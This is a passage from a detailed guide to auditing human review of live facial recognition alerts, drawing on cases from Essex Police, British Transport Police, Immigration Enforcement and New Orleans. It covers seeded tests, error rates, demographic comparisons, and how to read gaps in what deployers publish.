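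A second method uses live cameras and people who have agreed to take part. Essex Police already test their software by sending staff on a test watchlist past the cameras. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* describes a field test with paid actors. The auditor could also test the reviewers by pairing a volunteer's live picture with a watchlist picture of a consenting lookalike. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed the match, officers would approach the volunteer.

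Staff responding to a planted alert could still approach the wrong person in a crowd, for instance another man in a green coat like the volunteer's. An observer who knows the volunteer should walk nearby with a radio and call off any approach to anyone else. The volunteer should carry a card that explains the test. If a real alert arrives, the software should withdraw the planted one so that the reviewer never has to choose between them.

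### Measure the software and the reviewer together

Essex Police define their system's accuracy as the accuracy of the software combined with human decision-making. This is the right measure because a wrongful stop affects a passer-by the same way whether the software or the reviewer caused it.

The force's policy defines two false alert rates. The system rate counts every false alert the software raises, while the operational rate counts only those the operator does not dismiss as false. Suppose 100,000 people pass and the software raises 20 false alerts, of which the operator dismisses 15. The system rate is 0.02% and the operational rate is 0.005%, so the operator has apparently caught three-quarters of the false alerts. A force should publish both rates so that anyone can do this calculation.

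The calculation still relies on the operator's judgement whenever officers don't approach anyone. An operator who wrongly dismisses five correct alerts therefore makes the software look worse and the human check look better. Seeded tests avoid this problem because the auditor already knows the answers.

The policy's other measure of accuracy, the true recognition rate, does not depend on whether the operator accepted the alert. If the software recognises 90% of wanted people and operators accept 80% of those alerts, the system as a whole finds 72% of wanted people. A test with volunteers can measure this combined rate if the auditor also records the operators' decisions.

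### Compare demographic groups

Reviewers can score well overall and still do badly with one group of people. To detect this, testers should make each non-matching pair from two people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity. Almost anyone can tell a young white woman from an elderly Black man, so every reviewer would score very well on a test full of such pairs.

Splitting the results by group also requires many more pairs. If an auditor divides 300 non-matches equally among six groups, each group has 50, and a perfect score on 50 gives an upper limit of about 6% on the error rate. Lowering that limit to 1% for every group would take about 1,800 non-matches in total.

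Finding a difference between groups can take even more test cases. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of non-matches in one group and 10% in another, the test needs about 430 non-matches from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A deployer that tests only 50 per group would probably miss it, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the error rates are equal.

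Auditors should also compare what happens after an alert across demographic groups. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) examined three British police deployments and concluded that all three failed minimum ethical and legal standards. Among other things, it criticised the Metropolitan Police for not recording the demographic breakdown of the people officers approached, searched or arrested, according to ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments*. Without those records, nobody could tell whether officers acted on alerts more readily for some groups than for others.

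Calculating rates for each group also requires a count of how many people from that group walked past. When Essex Police test for fairness, an operator notes the apparent gender, ethnicity and age of passers-by. These guesses will sometimes be wrong, but they are better than no count. Volunteers in a seeded test can report these details themselves.

The ICO wants all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias that comes from who is on the watchlist. Essex Police don't normally keep a breakdown of their watchlists by race or gender, because they see no policing need for it. They would have to make an exception for the audit.

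### Rehearse a suspension

A reviewer may have written authority to stop the system but be unable to use it because nobody answers the phone. To test this, the auditor can hand the reviewer a card during a quiet period that reads, for example, "Camera 2 has produced five false alerts in ten minutes", and time how long it takes to stop the system.

The auditor should record how long it takes to reach someone with the power to suspend the system, how long that person takes to decide, and when the cameras actually stop comparing faces. Someone must also tell officers on the street to ignore alerts already sent. The school in Baltimore County failed at this step because the principal didn't know that the security team had cancelled the gun alert.

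AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation. For a police van, a reasonable standard would be that the reviewer can pause alerts within seconds and everyone on the ground knows they are paused within a minute or two. The deployer should also be able to say who may restart the system and what they must check first.

A rehearsal of stopping the system is more useful when the commander is on another call and a deputy has to act, because it is easy to pass if the commander knows about it and is standing by the van. The auditor should also check that the cameras have stopped scanning, since someone may only have switched off the screen. The auditor can do this, for example, by sending a volunteer on the test watchlist past the camera and then looking in the system's records for any faces it processed after the stop.

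A wanted person could walk past during the exercise, so it is best to hold it at the very end of a deployment.

### Interview people who were stopped

Only the person stopped can describe the encounter from their side, so the auditor should ask them what the officer said, whether the officer mentioned facial recognition, which documents they offered, how long the stop lasted and whether anyone explained how to complain. The auditor can then compare the answers with the officer's log entry.

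Reaching these people takes planning, because officers may not have recorded the name of someone they released after two minutes. The auditor shouldn't ask officers to collect more personal data just for an interview. Instead, officers could give everyone they stop a card with the auditor's contact details. People who feel badly treated may be more likely to call, so the results won't give a reliable average, but even one credible account can reveal a practice missing from the log.

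The deployer does well on this test if the two accounts broadly agree and officers let people go soon after learning that the match was wrong. It could cheat by suggesting friendly interviewees, not handing out the cards, or recording a wrongful stop as a casual conversation. Comparing the number of cards handed out with the number of approaches logged would expose some of this.

### Publish and repeat

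The deployer should announce the test, its size and its pass mark before the results are known. Otherwise it could run several tests and publish only the best result. Publishing the number of pairs and errors as well as a percentage lets outsiders calculate the upper limit themselves.

Audits need repeating because new software, different cameras, a much longer watchlist or a new team of reviewers can each change the results. AESIA advises special care whenever a system receives new data or a new version of its model. Most police forces could manage a full audit once a year, with a small seeded test every month and after every software update. A shop with two guards could do less, perhaps using test pictures from an independent body.

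### What should follow from the results

Deployers should decide in advance which results would make them change or stop the system, because a bad result is tempting to explain away once they have spent money on the cameras.

| Finding | Response | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| A few reviewers confirm far more non-matches than their colleagues | Take them off review and retrain them | They pass a test with new pictures |
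| The whole team makes many mistakes | Add time or staff, or improve the pictures and the screen | The team passes under the new conditions |
| Most wrongly confirmed alerts score just above the threshold | Raise the threshold | The deployer has checked how many correct alerts it will lose |
| Rejections don't reach officers, nobody can suspend the system in time, or the log can't explain a stop | Pause at once | The deployer passes the step it failed |
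| Results differ between demographic groups without a good explanation | Pause | The deployer has explained or corrected the difference and tested again |
| The deployer fails again after a pause, or can't provide the staff it needs | End the use | None |

The deployer should retrain reviewers who misunderstand something, such as what the similarity score means. Retraining helps less when a reviewer is bad at comparing faces, since experience alone doesn't seem to improve this skill. In that case, the deployer should choose another reviewer. The deployer should shut down a system that hardly ever finds anyone, even if its reviewers are excellent, because scanning the crowd is no longer justified.

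Essex Police paused their live facial recognition system over a possible difference between demographic groups. They had used it regularly since August 2024, and their last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office published its audit.

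Essex Police commissioned two studies of its facial recognition software. It stopped using the software after receiving the University of Cambridge's results and waited for those from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which arrived three months later. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that both studies found the software recognised Black men on the watchlist more reliably than anyone else. The difference was statistically significant in the Cambridge study but not in NPL's. Neither study found that the software wrongly flagged too many people.

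If two wanted men, one Black and one white, walked past Essex police's facial recognition cameras, the software was more likely to identify the Black man. The studies did not find that innocent Black people faced more false alerts. Readers could easily get that impression from *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, in which Wilding and Booth wrote that the cameras were significantly more likely to "target" Black people.

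Retraining reviewers would not have fixed this, because the extra alerts were correct. Raising the threshold wasn't an obvious remedy either, since Essex Police say a lower one may reduce bias in correct identifications. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, thought the results didn't support a threshold above 55, and advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need. He considered 51 possible, but thought a 1.7% gain in identifications might not be worth a 0.23% increase in the proportion of false alarms. The force kept the threshold at 55.

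In recommendations published by Essex County Council, the independent Essex Data Ethics Committee also advised the force not to ignore either study. It suggested bringing the two research teams together to work out why their results differed. It also suggested a plan for regular testing.

By 20 March 2026 the force was preparing to resume after revising its policies and updating the software, according to a BBC report that Big Brother Watch (2026) summarised. In May the force said it was confident that the system treated people equitably at a threshold of 55. At the end of October, Biometric Update still reported only that the force was confident it could resume.

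Pausing was the right decision, because the force had a credible warning that it couldn't yet explain. The case for resuming is less complete, because the force says its review of earlier deployments found no sign of disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest, but gives no numbers. If the force now uses the updated software, both studies may have tested an earlier version, and the new one needs its own test. Both studies also examined only the algorithm, while the force's own definition of accuracy includes human review, which a seeded test of its reviewers would cover.

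## What public documents should show and what their silence means

Most people who pass a camera can't watch or test the reviewers, so they depend on what the deployer publishes. British police forces now publish a good deal about live facial recognition, usually including who approves a deployment and who can stop it, but rarely how long reviewers spend on an alert or how often reviewers are wrong. Whether such a gap is a bad sign depends on what the deployer had to publish and how easily it could have published the missing information.

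### Which documents to look for

The table covers UK police forces.

| Document | What to look for in it | Must the force publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Whom the force may search for, where, and who approves it | In effect yes, because the courts require rules that limit officers' choices to be accessible to the public |
| Operating procedure | Who does what when an alert arrives | No specific duty |
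| Data protection impact assessment | Which errors the force foresaw and what it did about them | No, but the force must write it before starting |
| "Appropriate policy document" | How the force protects sensitive data | No, but the force must have one and show it to the ICO on request |
| Deployment results | Alerts, errors and arrests | No specific duty, though many forces promise to |
| Contract | Training, logs and support that the supplier must provide | Usually a notice of the award, and the contract itself only if it is worth over £5 million |
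| Algorithm register entry | A short summary, including what people decide | No, police forces take part voluntarily |

A police force can comply with a legal requirement to have a document without publishing it. British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) cites the requirement to have an appropriate policy document in place when processing sensitive data. The force has also published that document, the *LFR Appropriate Policy Document* (2026), although the law doesn't require it to do so.

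Guidance is weaker than law, and a deployer's own policy is usually weaker still. The Home Office's *IE LFR Legal Mandate 2.0* puts the surveillance camera code and the ICO's advice in a second tier, "Code and guidance", and Immigration Enforcement's own policy, procedures and leaflets in a third. An outsider can criticise a deployer for ignoring any of these, but should check a rule's tier before calling a breach unlawful.

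The UK's algorithm register uses a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers what people decide and what training they need. Government policy requires central departments to complete it, with exceptions for matters such as national security. Immigration Enforcement is part of the Home Office, a central department, so the register is worth searching. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* lists seven kinds of supporting document, but not a register entry.

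An outsider should check whether a register would have listed a system before drawing a conclusion from its absence. Once the EU's rules on high-risk systems apply, public authorities will have to register their use of these systems in an EU database, but police and border agencies will do so in a section closed to the public. A private supermarket won't have to register its use, although its supplier will have to register the product. In the United States, federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, and Washington State agencies must publish an accountability report before using facial recognition.

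### Six questions a document must answer

A deployer could answer these questions on a single page.

| Question | A useful answer | An answer that reveals little |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews each alert? | The role, the number of people, and whether the second sees the first one's verdict | There is always a human in the loop |
| With what training? | The content, the length, and a test that people can fail | All staff are fully trained |
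| How quickly? | The typical and shortest review times, and what happens to old alerts | Officers respond in real time |
| Who can stop the system? | A role that is on duty, and how often someone has used the power | Strong governance is in place |
| What does the log contain? | Each verdict, its time, its reason and the outcome | The system has a full audit trail |
| How often are reviewers wrong? | The number of false alerts they confirmed, and out of how many | The system is highly accurate |

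The answers should also be consistent across documents. If two documents assign the same decision to different people, staff may not know who should make it.

### What Immigration Enforcement and British Transport Police publish

Both organisations publish much more than most private operators do, including their policies and impact assessments, but what they publish leaves similar gaps on the six questions.

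| Question | Immigration Enforcement | British Transport Police |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews each alert? | Two documents give different answers | Named roles, but possibly only one person |
| With what training? | "Detailed" training, with no content or pass mark | A compulsory supplier course and a sign-off, with no pass mark |
| How quickly? | No answer | No answer |
| Who can stop the system? | The silver commander | The silver commander |
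| What does the log contain? | The reviewer's assessment, the decision and the outcome | Every alert, and every action a user takes |
| How often are reviewers wrong? | No answer | No error rate, but the force promises results that would allow an estimate |

Immigration Enforcement's operating procedure requires a second review by an immigration officer, but the Home Office's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template* (2026), a completed assessment despite its title, describes only the police officer's review. The arrangement also seems to have changed. PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) reported that an Immigration Enforcement officer would decide whether an alert was accurate.

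In the impact assessment, the Home Office rates "human error" by reviewers interpreting alerts as high in impact and low in likelihood, with a severity score of 12 out of 25. It gives misidentification the same two ratings but a score of 16, without explaining the difference. It then lowers the score for human error to 10 because of written procedures, training and supervision by the authorising officer. It gives no test result to support either the low likelihood rating or the reduced score.

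In November 2025 and February 2026, the cameras at Holyhead scanned 10,264 faces and produced two alerts, both correct, according to the results the Home Office published. This is a good result for the software, but reviewers received no false alerts, so the deployments couldn't have shown whether they would catch one.

Two rows of the February results each show an intervention and an arrest but no alerts. Officers may have recognised someone or become suspicious for another reason, but The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches* reports that the Home Office didn't explain how the arrests were connected to the system. The Home Office should have the explanation, because its procedure requires the evaluation after each deployment to record why officers engaged anyone without an alert.

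British Transport Police describe their records more fully, saying they keep an audit of everything users do on the system during a deployment. If the audit includes the time of each action, the force could work out how long reviewers spend on an alert without collecting new data.

The force also promises to publish separate totals for false alerts that reviewers rejected and those that officers discovered only after approaching someone. Outsiders could use these totals, like Essex Police's two false alert rates, to estimate what share of false alerts reviewers catch. The pilot had produced only one false alert by June 2026, too few for an estimate.

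### New Orleans: reports that left out the live alerts

New Orleans required publication. A 2022 ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crime investigations. Police had to send a still image to trained examiners at a state facility and later report the search to the city council.

In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that police had also been relying on live facial recognition for two years. A private network of more than 200 cameras, run by the non-profit Project NOLA, scanned for wanted people and sent alerts straight to officers' phones. The cameras played a role in dozens of arrests, most of which did not appear in the reports to the council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April 2025 while she checked whether they complied with the law.

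The official rules gave decent answers to some of the six questions, such as who reviewed a match. But those answers described the examiners, and the live alerts bypassed the examiners. The council had little reason to notice the omission, because it received reports that described a real process. An outsider can find such a gap only by comparing the reports with other evidence, such as arrest records, contracts or the cameras on the street.

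In this case, the public documents were silent and oversight was missing. But we can't tell from one case how often that happens, and journalists are more likely to expose a secret system with weak safeguards than a careful deployer who forgot to update a website.

### Why silence counts against a deployer

The deployer has the facts and can usually release them easily. A police force that knows how long its reviewers take can publish the figure in one line, while a resident would need months to find out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what should happen when sellers can truthfully disclose the quality of their goods at no cost. The sellers with the best goods disclose first. The next best then have to disclose too, or buyers will assume their goods are worse than they are, and so on until only the worst stay silent.

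The reasoning applies less strongly to police forces, because passers-by can't switch to a different force and a force may lose nothing by staying silent. Silence should therefore count more against a deployer when someone with power over it is asking, such as a council about to vote on its budget.

Designing oversight also produces documents, because someone has to write the training course, draw up the rota and decide what to log. Surrey Police's *Policy for the Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* lists training documents and user guides among the material behind its deployments. A force that has tested its reviewers will have the results. Data protection law adds to these documents, because a deployer must be able to demonstrate to the regulator, though not to the public, that it complies. The law doesn't specifically require a record of reviewers' errors, but a deployer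 that says human review protects people should have some evidence to show the regulator.

People also can't contest a process they can't see. A woman wrongly stopped at a station can't argue that the reviewer was rushed if she doesn't know there was a reviewer. This makes secrecy unfair even if the oversight works, but it isn't evidence that the oversight fails.

English civil courts reason about silence in a similar way. In *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a judge may draw an inference against a party that fails to call a witness who would be expected to have important evidence. There must already be some evidence on the point, however weak, and a good explanation for the witness's absence can reduce or remove the inference. It is sensible to apply the same conditions to a camera deployer's silence. The face-matching experiments already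 provide some evidence that reviewers miss false alerts, so it is reasonable to expect a deployer who claims that its own reviewers do better to respond to that evidence.

### How much silence changes the odds

The effect of silence depends on how much more common it is among deployers without working oversight than among those with it. In terms of odds:

odds after silence = odds before × (share of deployers with working oversight who are silent ÷ share of those without who are silent)

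Suppose someone starts with even odds that a deployer's oversight works. If 20% of deployers with working oversight publish nothing about it, and 60% of those without do the same, then:

1 × (0.20 ÷ 0.60) = 1/3

Odds of one to three mean a 25% probability that a silent deployer has working oversight. If publication is compulsory, deployers with working oversight have less excuse for silence. If only 5% of them are silent, and 60% of deployers without working oversight still are, the odds fall to one to 12, a probability of about 8%.

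All these shares are assumptions, and other assumptions can give very different results.

| Situation | Silent, with working oversight | Silent, without | Probability of working oversight after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Compulsory publication, which deployers without oversight often ignore | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| Compulsory publication, which nearly everyone obeys | 5% | 15% | 25% |
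| Small organisations that rarely publish anything | 60% | 80% | 43% |
| A fact that hardly anyone publishes | 90% | 95% | 49% |

A legal duty to publish makes silence stronger evidence of carelessness only if it affects careful deployers more than careless ones. If it persuades the same share of otherwise silent deployers in both groups to publish, as in the third row, a deployer that stays silent looks no worse than it would under voluntary publication.

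The last row is probably close to the truth for reviewers' error rates. Hardly any force publishes them, so when a force doesn't, that barely changes the odds that its reviewers are good. Given the experiments on face matching, even odds may be a generous starting estimate.

How confident a reader should be after silence depends heavily on how confident they were before it. With the first row's shares, a reader who began 80% confident would still be 57% confident, while one who began at 20% would fall to about 8%. Readers should therefore consider anything else they know, such as a good independent audit or a series of wrongful stops.

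It would also be wrong to apply the calculation separately to each unanswered question. Reducing the odds by a factor of three six times would leave them at one to 729, which is absurd. A single decision not to publish the operating procedure may explain all six gaps, and if so, they should count only once.

If 80% of deployers with working oversight publish a description of it, and 40% of those without working oversight do too, a published description is weaker evidence than silence. Starting from a 50% probability that a deployer has working oversight, finding a description raises it to only 67%, while finding none lowers it to 25%.

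### When silence has an innocent explanation

The Home Office told The Detail that it would not comment on operational matters. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a wanted man who learns that he is on the watchlist may take another route. But it would hardly help him to know that reviewers confirm 5% of false alerts, or that they usually take 12 seconds per alert. The Home Office could also have explained the two arrests at Holyhead in general terms without naming anybody, for example by confirming that an officer had recognised someone.

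Other forces' publications are a good test of whether secrecy is necessary. Sussex Police's *Standard Operating Procedure for the Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) is marked "Official - Sensitive" and carries a note that it isn't part of the publication scheme, yet the force has put it on its website. Another force therefore needs a specific reason to withhold the same kind of document. Readers should think less of a force's oversight if it refuses to explain who reviews alerts, but hardly any less if it withholds the names on its watchlist.

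**Small organisations.** A shop with three guards may have no one who writes policies, and its manager may check every alert carefully without ever describing how. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of poor oversight there (see the fourth row of the table). But having so few staff could also weaken the oversight, because there may be nobody to give a second opinion or relieve a tired reviewer. A short conversation with the manager is the fairest test, since someone who checks the alerts can answer most of the six questions from memory.

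Results that seem to be missing may be late or hard to find. Immigration Enforcement's last deployment of November 2025 was on the 29th, and the Home Office published the results on 9 January 2026 in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026). The February results are easy to miss because the Home Office added them to the same page, whose title still refers to November.

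Deployers have less excuse for publishing rules late, because they need the rules before a deployment starts. The Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement facial recognition policy* (2025) went online on 5 November 2025, five days before the first deployment. Version 2.0 appeared on 24 February 2026, the day the next deployment began. Immigration Enforcement had announced that trial eight days earlier, so people knew it was coming but had no time to study the new version before it started.

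Waiting a month or two for results is reasonable, but a missing policy or impact assessment should count against the deployer from the first day of scanning.

In its impact assessment, the Home Office mentions a "False Alert Procedure" for its staff to follow after a false match, and a report on tests from the first deployments. Neither is in the policy's list of supporting documents, but both may still exist, and an outsider can now ask for them by name. The reply would be more informative than their absence from the list. For example, a force that answers "we don't hold this information" when asked for its reviewers' error rate has in effect confirmed that it hasn't measured it.

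A document copied from a template can describe oversight that nobody practises. The Home Office limits Immigration Enforcement's deployments to ports, but its operating procedure discusses how much privacy people expect in "a busy Zone 1 central London thoroughfare". British Transport Police use the same example in their policy, where it makes more sense. Hertfordshire Constabulary's *Standard Operating Procedure for the Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* has almost the same title and summary as the Sussex document.

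Police forces can have good reason to copy each other's wording, because it can help neighbouring forces work together. Kent Police openly explain that they and Essex Police developed their joint procedure from Essex's own. But as more forces use the same template, readers can learn less from it about any one of them. If 80% of deployers publish the standard wording whether or not their oversight works, the wording isn't evidence that a particular deployer's oversight works.

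Evidence that a force uses its documents is more informative than their wording. Essex Police's procedure lists changes made to it, including a response to the two studies of possible bias and quarterly reviews of positive interventions. The force apparently revised the procedure in response to events. Outsiders can also check promises that are easy to observe. British Transport Police promise clearly signposted alternative routes so that railway passengers can avoid the cameras without inconvenience. Anyone at the station can see whether the signs are there, and a force that neglects its visible promises may be neglecting others.

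### How much weight to give it

If a deployer's public documents don't describe a safeguard, that is a good reason to ask about it and to stop giving the deployer credit for it. The omission isn't enough evidence to claim that nobody checks the alerts. A journalist can accurately write that a police force has published no evidence of how often its reviewers are wrong, but would need a witness, a log or an admission to write that the reviewers approve everything.

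Silence is more serious when a deployer has been asked a direct question. Suppose the probability of working oversight has already fallen to 25%, and that 30% of silent deployers with working oversight would refuse to answer a specific, harmless question, compared with 70% of those without. A refusal then lowers the probability to 12.5%. If the deployer also had a legal duty to publish the answer, it is reasonable to plan as if the safeguard doesn't exist until the deployer shows that it does.

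How much certainty someone needs depends on what they are deciding. A councillor voting on whether to pay for more cameras can refuse until the deployer provides evidence, because the deployer is asking for permission and is able to provide it. But a regulator who wants to fine the deployer has to establish a breach.

### Ask, request, complain

The first step is to ask. The Home Office's operating procedure gives an email address for Immigration Enforcement's facial recognition team. British Transport Police plan to invite community groups to observe deployments, and to discuss the system's performance at public meetings with the British Transport Police Authority, which oversees the force. Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the force also promised to publish dates and locations in advance, so a resident can go and ask the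 officers questions.

If that fails, anyone can send a UK public authority a freedom of information request, which it must normally answer within 20 working days. It may refuse if finding the information would take too long, usually more than 18 hours for a police force or 24 for a central government department. A request for totals is therefore safer than a request for every log entry. British Transport Police's *Freedom of Information request ref 01/FOI/25/3303* records a well-constructed example, in which the requester set a start date and asked whether the force had used live facial recognition and, if so, when and where. To learn about human review, a request could ask for:

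- the number of alerts in each deployment, and how many the reviewers rejected
- the number of accepted alerts that officers later found to be false
- the median and shortest review times
- the reviewers' training material and any test results, without names
- the date, duration and reason for each suspension of the system.

An authority can withhold information that would be likely to harm law enforcement, but it must explain why and weigh the harm against the public interest in disclosure. If the authority refuses a request, the requester should ask it to review the decision and then complain to the ICO, which can order the information's release. The ICO also handles complaints about how an organisation used someone's personal data, and it can demand documents that are not released to the public.

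Someone who has been stopped should complain in writing the same day, because Immigration Enforcement and British Transport Police normally delete the data behind an alert within 24 hours. The complaint should ask the deployer to keep both pictures, the similarity score and the reviewer's decision.

Freedom of information law doesn't cover shops and other private businesses, but a customer can ask a shop for the personal data it holds about them, which it must normally provide within a month. For someone the system flagged, this may include the alert and what staff wrote about it. A customer the system never flagged will probably get nothing, because the software has already deleted their template. They can still ask the manager to tell them who checks the alerts.
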